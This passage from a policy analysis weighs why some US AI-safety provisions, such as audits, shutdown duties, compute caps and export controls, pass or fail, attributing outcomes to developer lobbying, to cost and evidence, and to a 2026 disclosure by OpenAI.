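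Industry opposition explains more of the details. Provisions tended to survive when at least one leading developer accepted them. Legislators removed the proposed agency from SB 1047 after Anthropic objected, Anthropic supported SB 53 just after legislators removed its audit requirement, and the Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement once two developers backed it. Liability proposals also do better when someone other than the developers would pay. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill doesn't target the companies whose models produce the images.

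But developers haven't got everything they wanted. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in some form despite the money spent against its author. Chip export controls have been in force since 2022, even though they restrict computing power and Nvidia fought them. One reason is that they needed no new vote, because the Commerce Department issued them under an existing law. They also rest on rivalry with China, which both parties take seriously, and most of the direct burden falls on foreign buyers. Still, according to Lau and colleagues, months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to the decision to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By late 2026 members of both parties were trying to put tighter controls into the defence bill.

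The remaining explanation is cost and evidence. A compute cap or a moratorium would impose large costs on domestic companies and their customers to prevent a harm that hasn't happened, while a published report costs a company very little. A reasonable legislator could prefer the cheaper rule without any lobbying. If this were the main reason, better evidence should revive the stronger provisions, and in 2026 it did to some extent. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, sponsors from both parties revived the shutdown duty that had failed with SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act fits this explanation less well. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its sponsors unveiled the bill, including its enforcement powers, on the same Tuesday as OpenAI's disclosure, so they must have drafted the emergency orders earlier, perhaps with the export-control episode in mind.

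The explanations also overlap, since developers argue that a rule is costly and unsupported by evidence, and opponents can then offer testing as the way to get that evidence. Two cases help a little to separate them. In Illinois, developers' consent seems to have been enough to revive audits, which are cheap for a company that already runs tests. The shutdown duty in the Kill Switch Act was revived only after an actual break-in. No accident so far has led to a serious attempt in Congress to cap training compute, and the one bill with a general moratorium had no Republican sponsor.
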